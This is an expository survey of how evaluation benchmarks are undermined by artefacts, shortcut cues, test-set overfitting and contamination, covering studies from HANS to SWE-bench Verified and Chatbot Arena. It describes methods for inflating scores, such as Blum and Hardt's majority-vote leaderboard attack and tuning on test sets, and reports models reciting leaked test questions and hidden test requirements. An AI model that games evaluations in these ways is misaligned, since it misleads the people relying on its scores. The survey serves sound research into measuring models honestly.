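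"Right for the Wrong Reasons" (McCoy et al., 2019) tested four models trained on MNLI, including ESIM and BERT. All four did well on MNLI's own test set. They were then tested on HANS, a dataset built to detect reliance on shallow rules, such as assuming that a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. The models were nearly perfect when these rules gave the right answer, but mostly scored below 10% when the rules gave the wrong one, where guessing would score 50%. BERT did best overall, but its accuracy varied by sentence type. It scored 39% on examples like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist", which does not entail "The actor saw the doctor", and 0% when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object.

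McCoy and colleagues thought BERT's 0% score was unlikely to mean that it couldn't represent who did what to whom, because another researcher had found that it was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. They mostly blamed the training data, and showed that adding HANS-like examples to it reduced the errors. The model's design also mattered. SPINN, which receives each sentence's grammatical structure as part of its input, did better than ESIM on the two narrower rules after training on the same examples.

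HANS is itself a fixed test set. It was built from a guess about which shortcut models were taking, using questions on which that shortcut fails, and its sentences were written without trying them on a model. Such a set gives a clearer diagnosis than a list of adversarial questions because every error is evidence about one suspected cause. But someone has to suspect the cause first, and a model that passes may be using a different shortcut.

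### Answering multiple-choice questions from the options alone

Many tests of recent language models are multiple-choice, and the equivalent of hiding the premise is to show the options without the question. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, did this with 12 models from six families, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. They drew 1,000 questions each from ARC (school science), MMLU (college subjects) and SuperGPQA (graduate subjects). Each model answered with and without the question, and with and without first reasoning step by step.

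Every model scored well above chance when shown only the answer options. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, where most questions have four options and guessing gives about 25%. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy in most of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the models saw the question, but in only 15 when they didn't. Longer reasoning by GPT-5 Mini did little to improve accuracy.

On ARC and MMLU, the models did far better with the question than without it, so the options can't fully explain their scores. On SuperGPQA, however, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Cohere's Command R scored about the same with or without the question when they answered without reasoning. Their ordinary scores may therefore reflect little more than what they could work out from the options. When the models reasoned first, the gap between their scores with and without the question widened noticeably.

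To see how models answered ARC questions without seeing the question, Balepur and colleagues read 180 of the reasoning texts that three models produced and sorted them by strategy. Some of the reasoning was plainly a shortcut, as when one model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number on the list. In other cases the model recalled facts about the options, ruled out false ones, noticed what several had in common, or guessed the missing question and answered it. On ARC, the guessed question matched the real one 83% of the time when the model chose the right option, but only 9% of the time when it chose a wrong one. Texts that relied on shallow cues were more likely to end in a wrong answer.

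Balepur and colleagues concluded that success without the question is not always a flaw, and compared it to a student with partial knowledge making an informed guess. The comparison has some merit, since a model needs to know some science to see that one option is a universal truth and another is false. But a model that had seen the benchmark in training could also "guess" the missing question by remembering it. None of the guesses matched an original word for word, but Balepur and colleagues say they cannot rule out leakage. The models' written reasoning passed three checks of whether it agrees with their answers, which is some evidence but not proof that it reflects the real cause of those answers. The models were also prompted to use any strategy necessary, so they may use different strategies when they have the question.

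*Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (February 2026) notes that experiments on both memorised and inferred questions have not yet established how models do so well. It also lists signs that the format itself affects answers, such as changes in accuracy when someone reorders the options or adds a space after the question.

Whether inferring the question counts as cheating depends on what the score is for. It may not matter in a comparison of how much science two models know, because the inference takes knowledge. It does matter if the score is meant to show how often a model will answer users correctly, because users rarely supply four options with the right answer among them. Inferring the question then inflates the score in the same way as a preference for messy numbers.

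Having language models write the questions doesn't avoid artefacts. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) describes an experiment in which three language models wrote inference data in the style of SNLI. Classifiers trained only on the hypotheses were highly accurate on this data too. They also transferred much better to another language model's data than to SNLI, so the models seem to share more writing habits with each other than with SNLI's crowdworkers.

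### Repairing a fixed test set

Gururangan and colleagues warned that deleting the questions that contain a cue can create a new artefact. In the worked example, "not" occurs in 50 of 100 contradictions and 5 of 100 entailments. If the organisers delete those 50 contradictions, "not" remains only in entailments and predicts that label perfectly. Deletion also removes sound questions, such as one that tests whether a model can infer from a dog running through a field that an animal is outdoors. Because no single question is at fault, Gururangan and colleagues suggested balancing the cues across the labels instead of trying to eliminate them.

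To make a contrast set, a term Matt Gardner and colleagues introduced in 2020, someone edits an existing test question slightly so that the right answer changes. McCoy and colleagues' opening example works the same way. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not. Every word of the hypothesis appears in both premises, so a model that relies on matching words gives the same answer twice and gets one of the pair right. Its accuracy is 50%, or zero if the scorer gives credit only when both answers are right.

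The edit stops a cue from predicting the label only if it leaves that cue unchanged. An editor who turned every entailment into a contradiction by inserting "not" would bring back the artefact from the worked example. Editing can also improve training data. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) describe earlier experiments in which crowdworkers revised documents until a different label applied. Models trained on the revised documents did better on data from other sources.

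For multiple-choice tests, the more direct repair is to fix the options or remove them. One ARC question asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic (heat-releasing) reaction and offers a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro found the right answer without seeing the question by choosing the only option that doesn't belong in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is just as correct, the model picked the bottle as the odd one out. Guides to writing exams already advise making all the options the same kind of thing. This was a single example, and Balepur and colleagues did not rewrite a whole benchmark.

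Without options, a model has to produce the answer itself and has nothing to eliminate or compare, but its answers are harder to mark. A car engine, a gas stove and a lit match would all answer the question about exothermic reactions, and the answer key lists only one of them. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (August 2026) includes a two-stage compromise. A model first gives a short answer with the options hidden, and a language model then receives that answer along with the options and picks the one that fits best. This keeps the marking simple, but the matching model is instructed to choose the closest option even if the answer is imperfect or incomplete, so a vague answer can earn a point that a strict marker would refuse.

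### What adversarial writing changes

Adversarial writing discourages artefacts because an example that fits a pattern the target model relies on won't fool it. If the model labels every sentence containing "not" a contradiction, a writer who needs a contradiction can't fool it by adding "not", but a writer who needs an entailment can.

Testing only on examples that the target model got wrong can reverse an artefact rather than remove it. Suppose the target sorts examples into contradictions and entailments solely by whether they contain "not", labelling those with "not" as contradictions. Its errors are entailments with "not" and contradictions without it. If a test set contained only the target's errors, as the test sets of Adversarial NLI do, the opposite rule would score 100%. Real target models use many cues as well as the premise, so the effect should be far weaker, but it is a reason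 to run partial-input tests on adversarial data too.

Nie and colleagues ran them. They trained RoBERTa with and without the premises and tested it on each round, where guessing gives 33%.

| Training data | Input | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI | MNLI (matched) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MNLI | Hypothesis only | 33.1% | 29.4% | 32.2% | 71.8% | 62.0% |
| Adversarial NLI | Hypothesis only | 51.0% | 42.6% | 41.5% | 47.0% | 51.9% |
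| All, including FEVER | Hypothesis only | 49.7% | 46.3% | 42.8% | 71.4% | 60.2% |
| All, including FEVER | Premise and hypothesis | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% | 92.6% | 91.0% |

Models that rely on cues learned from SNLI and MNLI score at or slightly below chance on Adversarial NLI, so its writers succeeded in making those cues useless. But Adversarial NLI has cues of its own. A model trained only on its hypotheses scored 51.0% on the first round and more than 41% on the other two. Nie and colleagues suggested that contradictions might still contain more negation. They described the scores as slightly above chance, which understates the first-round result of about 18 points above chance.

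With all the training data, RoBERTa scored only 2.6 and 1.6 points higher on the second and third rounds with the premises than without them. Both gaps are small enough to be due to chance on tests of 1,000 and 1,200 questions. Nie and colleagues ruled out poor training data as the reason, because RoBERTa reached 86.3% on MNLI after training on Adversarial NLI alone. They concluded that the test questions were too hard. That may be right, but the improvement from training is still poor evidence that RoBERTa became better at reading the premises. Its third-round score rose from 22.1% with only SNLI and MNLI to 44.4% with all the training data, but a model that was never given the premises did almost as well.

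### Cues and variety over 20 rounds

Adversarial NLI has no matching set of questions from similar writers working without a model. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) provides this comparison. Over 20 rounds, separate groups of crowdworkers wrote hypotheses about the same ten passages with no model, with a fixed model, or with one retrained after each round. The only labels were entailment and contradiction.

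| | No model | Fixed model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis-only accuracy | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Share of contradictions (the more common label) | 58.5% | 56.3% | 54.6% |
| Entailments among hypotheses with over 90% word overlap | 54.2% | 49.2% | 47.3% |
| Distinct words | 4,000 | 4,200 | 4,300 |
| Distinct pairs of neighbouring words | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Similarity to the closest other hypothesis | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
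| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |

Hypothesis-only accuracy was 75.4% on the ordinary data and 69.7% on the data that people wrote against the updated model. Part of that difference comes from the balance of labels, since always answering "contradiction" would score 58.5% on the ordinary data and 54.6% on the adversarial data. Hypothesis-only accuracy exceeded these baselines by 16.9 and 15.1 points, or 41% and 33% of the possible improvement. Updating the model made no difference to this cue, because the fixed model did equally well.

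The hypothesis-only accuracy of 69.7% is well above chance, and adversarial writing had left most of the hypothesis-only signal in place. Some of that signal may not be an artefact. With hundreds of hypotheses about each passage, a model could learn what the passages contain from the labelled hypotheses and then judge new ones correctly. This would be harder in SNLI, which has many captions and only a few hypotheses for each.

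Adversarial writing did far more to weaken the cue that HANS was built to test, which is high word overlap between the passage and the hypothesis. In the ordinary data, 41.5% of all hypotheses were entailments, compared with 54.2% of those that shared over 90% of their words with the passage. This difference of 12.7 points fell to 5.5 in the data written against the fixed model and to 1.9 in the data written against the updated model, where high overlap gave almost no indication of the answer.

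Wallace and colleagues also concluded that the adversarial data were more diverse. They compared samples of equal size and found more distinct words and word pairs in the set from the updated model. But its sentences were 20% longer, and longer sentences would add distinct words anyway, so the 7% rise in distinct words is weak evidence of a richer vocabulary. Potts and colleagues had avoided this problem by drawing the same number of words from each sentence. Wallace and colleagues also compared each hypothesis with the one most like it in the same set, using BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences. These scores are somewhat better evidence. The hypotheses from the updated model resembled each other least. Those from the fixed model resembled each other slightly more than the ordinary ones did, as one would expect if writers who face the same model for 20 rounds keep repeating what works.

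The sentences also became steadily more grammatically complex over the rounds with the updated model, but their complexity stayed about the same with the fixed model or no model.

### Word overlap in reading comprehension

The best-known shortcut in reading comprehension is to take the answer from the part of the passage that uses the same words as the question. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) asked people to write SQuAD-style questions that a model would answer wrongly. The researchers did this separately for three models of increasing strength: BiDAF (an older neural network), BERT and RoBERTa.

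Bartolo and colleagues measured the longest run of words that each question shares with its passage. The average was 3.0 words for SQuAD, 2.2 for questions written against BiDAF, 2.1 for BERT and 2.0 for RoBERTa. They also read 100 questions from each set. For 57% of the SQuAD questions, the passage stated the answer in almost the same words as the question. For questions written against BiDAF, that fell to 8%. Most of the drop in shared wording therefore came with BiDAF, the weakest of the three models, and using stronger models reduced it only a little further.

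The low word overlap between questions and paragraphs in "Beat the AI" may come partly from the instructions rather than entirely from the model's answers. The writing page told people that the AI was quite smart and advised them to avoid words from the paragraph. Low overlap also doesn't necessarily make questions more realistic. NaturalQuestions, a dataset of real search queries, has explicitly stated answers in 42% of cases, which is much closer to SQuAD than to the adversarial sets. A model that matches words will do badly on the "Beat the AI" questions but may do reasonably well for people using a search engine.

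### New habits in place of old ones

Writers who try to beat a model also develop habits that depend on the model. Kaushik and colleagues randomly assigned people to write questions against BERT, against a similar model called ELECTRA, or with no model, so differences between the groups should come from the set-up rather than the people. They sorted samples of 100 questions by type. With no model, 7 in 100 questions required numerical reasoning, compared with 18 in 100 of all attempts against BERT and 11 in 100 of those that fooled it. The writers seem to have overestimated how often numerical questions would fool BERT. Questions written against ELECTRA showed no such increase. Numerical reasoning was required in 9 in 100 of all attempts and 8 in 100 of the successful ones, compared with 10 in 100 for ELECTRA's comparison group.

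Questions beginning with "when" were less common in the sets written against either model. In the development sets for BERT, which had about 1,130 questions each, 148 such questions were written without a model, compared with 103 among all adversarial attempts and 50 among the successful ones. For ELECTRA, with about 1,456 questions per set, the counts were 223, 157 and 86. Both models were probably good at finding dates, and writers earned a bonus only when a model failed. Some writers wrote puzzles about the text itself, although the instructions forbade it. One question asked for the number that was one digit less than the largest number in the passage.

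Bartolo and colleagues found a similar dependence on the target model. They read 100 questions from each set and found comparisons in 11 of those written against BiDAF, 1 written against BERT and 3 written against RoBERTa. BiDAF was worse at comparisons, so question writers had more reason to use them against it.

An unusual mix of question types makes a test unrepresentative, but it is an artefact only if the type of question also helps a model predict the answer. For example, Potts and colleagues' writers repeatedly reported a favourable opinion and then said it was wrong. A model could learn that the closing phrase reverses the verdict without understanding either half of the sentence.

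Writers have a reason to drop a new habit of this kind only if the target model has learned it. In the worked example, a target that relies on "not" gives writers a reason to spread that word more evenly across the labels. If the target ignores length, writers have no reason to stop making their neutral sentences long, and another model can use length to predict the label. Gururangan and colleagues suggested in 2018 that data collectors could add a system that flags hypotheses with overused patterns. A hypothesis-only classifier would be a natural choice, because it relies on the cues that a target given the full question may ignore.

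Models trained on adversarial data also still rely on some old cues. Nie and colleagues tested RoBERTa on a set of published stress tests, each aimed at one weakness, before and after adding Adversarial NLI to its training data. Its accuracy rose from 62.1% to 80.6% on numerical reasoning, which writers had used heavily, but barely changed on misleading negation (61.9% to 62.2%) and misleading word overlap (67.9% to 67.4%), both measured on the matched genres. The models from the 20-round study did no better on HANS, even when they had trained on data in which word overlap no longer predicted the answer.

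## Overfitting to a fixed test set

A model's score on an old test can rise for three reasons. Its developers may have tried many versions and kept the one that scored best on it. The training data may have included questions or answers from the test, which is called contamination. Or the model may be better at the task, in which case scores climb until the test is saturated. The first two are overfitting. All three look alike on a leaderboard, so researchers tell them apart mainly by writing new questions and checking which models' scores fall.

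### Testing many models on the same questions

Suppose a researcher trains $k$ models and only then tests them all on the same $n$ questions. Each measured accuracy will differ a little from the model's true accuracy by luck. For one model, the chance of a difference larger than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$, a standard result known as Hoeffding's inequality. For $k$ models, the chance that at least one of them is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $k$ times as large. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from this bound. Setting it equal to a small probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

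$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, each of the $k$ measured accuracies is within $\varepsilon$ of its true value. For 1,000 models, 10,000 questions and $\delta = 0.05$, $\varepsilon$ is about 2.3 percentage points. With the same questions and $\delta$, it is 1.4 points for a single model and 3.0 for a million. The margin grows slowly because it depends on the number of models only through a logarithm. It depends much more on the number of questions, and with 500 questions it is over 10 points for 1,000 models.

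This guarantee requires the researcher to fix all the models before seeing any scores. In practice, people look at a score, change the model and test again, so each new model depends partly on chance in the earlier scores. Blum and Hardt show how misleading the scores can become with an attack on a test of $n$ yes-or-no questions with secret answers. Without reading the questions, the attacker submits $k$ sheets of random answers, each of which scores close to 50%. The attacker keeps the sheets that scored above 50% and takes their majority answer to each question. The vote combines the sheets' slight advantages over chance, so the resulting sheet beats 50% by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{k/n}$.

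With 4,000 questions and 1,000 random sheets, the combined sheet would score about 61% by a rough calculation, but still only 50% on new questions. The bound limits the error to 3.6 points for 1,000 sheets fixed in advance, but it doesn't apply to the combined sheet, which was not one of them. The attacker could have produced any of $2^k$ combinations, depending on which sheets happened to beat 50%, so the bound has to cover them all. Replacing $k$ with $2^k$ turns the logarithm into a term proportional to $k$, which gives the $\sqrt{k/n}$.

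### The Ladder

The attack works because the leaderboard gives an exact score for every submission. Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, shows a new score only when a submission beats the participant's previous best by more than a set margin $\eta$, and it rounds that score to a multiple of $\eta$. Otherwise it repeats the old best score, so the participant learns only that the new submission did not beat it by more than $\eta$.

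Scores run from 0 to 1, so a participant can make at most about $1/\eta$ such improvements, however many submissions they send. That greatly reduces the number of different models their feedback could have led them to. With a suitable margin, the error in the best score shown grows no faster than

$$\left(\frac{\ln(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

up to a constant factor. The number of submissions is back inside a logarithm. But the guarantee is loose at ordinary sizes. For 1,000 submissions and 10,000 questions, Blum and Hardt's full formula still allows an error of about 16 points.

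The Ladder did much better than that in their simulation of the attack, where its error was no larger than expected from chance alone. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, using a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin by requiring each improvement to exceed one standard error. The top ten changed by only a few places. Kaggle's own leaderboard had shown little overfitting in that contest, so the replay is evidence that the Ladder does no harm, but not that it prevents overfitting.

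The Ladder also assumes that each participant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) gives a bound on the number of test questions needed when a participant has several accounts, and this bound grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

### New test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10

By 2019, researchers had spent almost a decade tuning models on the same two sets of images: CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has larger ones in a thousand. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested whether the progress was real by rebuilding both test sets (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). They drew new pictures from the original sources, limited the ImageNet ones to a similar period, and followed the original labelling instructions. They then ran a wide range of published models on the new sets, which had 2,000 images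 for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

| Test | Model | Original set | New set | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet (an early neural network) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

Every model did worse, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Recht and colleagues split the rise in a model's error into three parts. Using $\hat{R}$ for measured error and $R$ for expected error, as before,

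$$\hat{R}_{\text{new}} - \hat{R}_{\text{old}} = (R_{\text{old}} - \hat{R}_{\text{old}}) + (R_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{old}}) + (\hat{R}_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{new}})$$

The first bracketed term is overfitting to the old test set, the second is any difference in difficulty between the two sources, and the third is sampling error in the new images. Sampling error can't explain drops in accuracy this large, since 10,000 images give a margin of error of about one percentage point.

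To test whether overfitting caused the drop in accuracy, Recht and colleagues compared older and newer models. The newer models lost the least accuracy on the new images, although overfitting should have made them lose the most, because they came out of more years of tuning on the same test images. Each extra percentage point of accuracy on the original test set went with 1.7 extra points on the new images for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. The models' rankings hardly changed, and most of the models that swapped places had nearly equal accuracy on the original set.

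That leaves difficulty as the likelier cause, and an experiment with ImageNet showed how easily it can change. Recht and colleagues had recorded what share of workers selected each picture as belonging to its class. They matched their main test set to the original on this measure as closely as they could, and average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original. It was 3.2 points lower on a set of pictures that at least 70% of workers had selected, and 2.1 points higher on a set of the pictures workers selected most often. All three sets had correct labels and came from the same pool, yet average accuracy varied by about 14 points.

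Harder pictures can lower every score without changing how classifiers rank. Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which every picture has a difficulty and every classifier has a skill. Accuracy rises with the gap between skill and difficulty, following the cumulative normal curve. If all the pictures become harder by half a standard deviation, a classifier at 84% loses 15 points and falls to 69%, while one at 98% loses about 4 and falls to 94%. The weaker classifier loses more, much as happened on CIFAR-10.

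On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, newer models also did better on pictures nobody had tuned them on. Their progress was therefore not mostly adaptation to particular test questions, which is the strongest charge against fixed test sets. The scores themselves held up less well. A model that scored 83% on ImageNet scored 72% on new pictures collected in almost the same way. Recht and colleagues also could not rule out overfitting that raised every model's original score by about the same amount, since that would not change the ranking.

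### Evidence from 120 competitions

Kaggle's competitions avoid the problem of matching difficulty between test sets. The organisers usually split the test questions at random into a public part, which supplies scores during the contest, and a private part, which decides the winner. Both parts come from the same source, so a systematic fall from public to private scores suggests overfitting. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each.

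"A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning" looks most closely at 34 Kaggle contests scored by accuracy. In most of these, the average gap between scores on the public and private parts of the test set was within 2 percentage points and about as likely to favour one part as the other. Five contests had larger gaps, but one did not have a proper random split, and the other four had very small test sets or data from only seven people. Among the top tenth of submissions, where overfitting should be worst, the gap in the largest contests was about 1 point at most. The most popular contest received 35,247 submissions and had almost no gap.

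There were some signs of mild overfitting. Statistically significant gaps were more common than chance would explain, especially among the best submissions, though with very large test sets even a tiny gap is significant. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against this kind of overfitting.

People overfit to test sets much less than Blum and Hardt's attacker does. One reason may be that they act as if they were using the Ladder, paying attention to a score only when it clearly beats the previous best. Another is that their models resemble each other. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania and colleagues (2019) found that ImageNet models gave the same predictions far more often than their accuracy alone would imply. They also proved that such similarity limits overfitting, since similar models provide fewer chances to score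 well by luck.

In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured how scores change when researchers break the rule against using the test set to choose hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, such as how fast the model learns. They trained 36,000 models on five image and language tasks. For each of 40 combinations of model type and task, they tried 30 settings at a time and picked the best using either separate validation data or the test set. Choosing on the test set raised average scores by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.3 to 2.8 points on a small inference dataset.

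When every model got this advantage, the rankings stayed the same on three tasks, and on each of the other two, one pair of nearly tied models swapped places. When only one model got it, 18 of the 40 moved up. So this kind of cheating hardly distorts a comparison if everyone does it equally, but can easily distort it otherwise. The experiment chose settings at random, which is a weak form of adaptation. A developer who used each score to choose the next setting could gain more.

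### New problems in school mathematics

Language models brought a second danger, because their training data includes much of the public internet and so may include test questions. GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems from 2021, was one of the most widely used tests. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) paid people to write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the same style, without help from language models.

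A difference in difficulty had probably caused the drops in accuracy on ImageNet, so Zhang and colleagues tried to make their new problems as hard as the old ones. They matched the number of steps in the solutions and the size of the answers, and threw out any problem on which a second person got a different answer. They then mixed one new problem with four old ones and asked people to find the odd one out. People succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, a separate group solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier. Two language models that predated GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets.

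Some models lost up to 8 points on the new problems. Nearly every version of Microsoft's Phi and Mistral's models did worse on them, while the leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, lost little or nothing. The losses were uneven, unlike those on ImageNet, so GSM8K had overstated some models' ability relative to others. The overfitted models had still learned some arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but could solve more than half of the new problems.

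Contamination explains only part of this. Zhang and colleagues estimated how likely each model was to generate GSM8K's test problems word for word, as a sign that it had seen them in training. Models that were more likely to do so tended to lose more accuracy on GSM1k, but the relationship was modest. One of the most overfitted models gave the test problems a fairly low probability. Its developers may have trained it on very similar problems, or picked the version that scored best on GSM8K. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K problems in their published training data but showed almost no overfitting.

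The leading models may also have seen the test questions but been capable enough to answer them without that help. Zhang and colleagues lean towards this explanation because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family with no sign of overfitting, and Mistral is unlikely to have removed the test questions from the training data for that model alone. If they are right, the same leaked question can raise a weak model's score a lot while barely changing a strong model's.

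### Contamination in 2026

Exposure is hard to measure from outside, and estimates of how contaminated a test is depend heavily on the method. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) applied two methods to the same 513 questions from MMLU, a test of college subjects. A search for matching text flagged 13.8% of the questions as contaminated. When they hid a word or an answer option and asked six models to fill it in, they found signs of memorisation for 72.5% of the questions. The two methods measure different things, and a model can sometimes guess a missing word without having seen the question.

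*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) used a stricter method to test four base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants. Each model received a few solved examples and one test question, and had to keep writing after answering. The paper counted another test question as leaked only if the model then wrote it out in full, with its options and correct answer, and it appeared nowhere in the input. After the first MMLU question in one subject, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next three in order. It also reproduced a programming problem down to the misspelling "examble".

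ERNIE reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, along with their reference solutions. It also reproduced 85% of OpenBookQA's science questions and 80% of GSM8K's math problems. DeepSeek's base model reproduced 9% of HumanEval, none of OpenBookQA and under 1% of GSM8K. To estimate how much each score depended on leaked questions, the researchers marked every leaked question wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's model and one from Tencent lost less than 2 points each.

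That adjustment is harsh, because a model might have solved some leaked questions anyway. In the published figures, ERNIE still scored about 97% on the OpenBookQA questions that it did not reproduce. On GSM8K, it scored about 86% on the questions it did not reproduce and 92% on those it did. The model may well have trained on the whole of both tests and failed to reproduce some questions exactly, so nobody knows how many of the 16.6 lost points it would have earned without seeing the questions in training.

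The same paper reports signs of leakage in models that work as agents. One task was to write a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, with no stated limits on the singers' ranges. When the researchers prompted Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading Chinese model, to list its instructions, it gave all four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check. While solving tasks normally, it mentioned apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3. An automatic judge made these counts, so they are less certain than word-for-word matches.

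K3.1 Pro also scored 83.8% on 89 familiar coding tasks and 68.0% on altered versions of them. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* treats these drops as a sign of overfitting, which is plausible. But the ImageNet results are a reason for caution, because the altered tasks may also be harder for a model that has never seen the originals.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

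SWE-bench gives a model a real bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and asks it to repair the code. The repair counts as correct if it passes tests that the model can't see. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these problems and kept 500 sound ones as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of coding ability. On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

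The first was bad tests. OpenAI's engineers audited 138 problems that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the bug report never mentioned. One passed only solutions containing a function named `get_annotation`, a name the report did not give. Other tests checked for fixes to additional bugs that the report left out. The audit covered only hard problems, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole set, but about 82 of the 500 problems are still flawed. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%, and the best result at the time was 80.9%.

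The second reason was contamination. OpenAI used GPT-5 to test what GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had memorized, varying the prompts over 15 turns for each problem. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact wording from the problem description for at least some tasks. Gemini produced a task's description and repair, including the line numbers, when given only the task's identifier and a request for its text.

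The two faults made each other worse. A model is unlikely to pass a test that requires a name missing from the problem description unless it has seen that name before. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its reasoning on one of them mentioned that the project had added a parameter called `edit_only` around version 4.1. The hidden tests required this parameter, but the description did not ask for it. Among high scores, an extra point was therefore more likely to come from memory than from skill. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) similarly argues that once an old test is partly saturated and partly leaked, most of the useful information comes from the few questions that are still both hard and unseen.

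OpenAI did not estimate how much contamination had raised scores overall. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) tried to. It flagged a problem if the model could complete rare snippets of the project's code, a sign that the model had trained on that project, and if the repair was still in the code when the model's training data ended. Removing the flagged problems lowered the success rates of the ten best entries by more than a fifth on tasks that would take a person one to four hours. The effect of removing flagged problems shrank from 40% for models from 2023 to 5% for models from 2025.

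Part of the fall may reflect which problems remained. A problem counts as clean if the project's developers later rewrote the fix, and bugs whose fixes were rewritten may be unusually hard. The shrinking effect fits the GSM1k result that stronger models depend less on having seen the answers. It is also compatible with the November findings, because models can recite more test questions than before while relying on them less.

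### Choosing which model to submit

Chatbot Arena ranks models by having users type in a prompt, read two anonymous replies and vote for the better one. The prompts are always new, so no one can memorise the test. But *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 versions privately on the site shortly before it released Llama 4.

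Singh and colleagues tested the effect of luck by submitting the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of about 20 points either way, so chance could easily produce a gap of 17, and a developer who may discard the lower score can benefit from it. If those are ordinary 95% margins, the highest score among 27 identical models would be about 20 points too high on average. Meta's versions presumably differed in quality as well, and choosing a better model is not overfitting, but the published score doesn't show how much of the lead comes from quality and how much from luck.

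Private testing also gives companies more of the users' prompts to train on. Singh and colleagues tested the effect of adding Arena data to a model's training mix. On a test made from similar prompts, the model's win rate was 23.5% with no Arena data and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mix. The added data did little for other tasks. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. The findings apply to the site's rules in early 2025.

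This is the unequal case from the experiment by Fregonara and colleagues. A lot of tuning can leave a ranking intact if everyone does about the same amount, but here some companies had dozens of attempts and others had one. Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score and capping the number of private versions.

### Secret and renewed test sets

Keeping a test secret protects it from contamination through the internet but not from overfitting through repeated scoring, since Blum and Hardt's attacker needed only the scores. To prevent this overfitting too, organisers have to limit feedback, as the Ladder does, or hold back some questions until the end, as Kaggle does. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and turning one into a development set after each round.

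Secrecy is also hard to maintain. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private, but to test commercial models they had to send every problem to the companies that ran them. They trusted the companies not to train on the problems, but kept a few more in reserve in case they did. A secret test is also harder for outsiders to check. Anyone could inspect SWE-bench Verified, and its engineers had screened every problem, yet it took another large audit to expose the faulty tests. Only the owners of a secret set could carry out such an audit. OpenAI now favours privately written tests with expert graders, which it says take a lot of resources.

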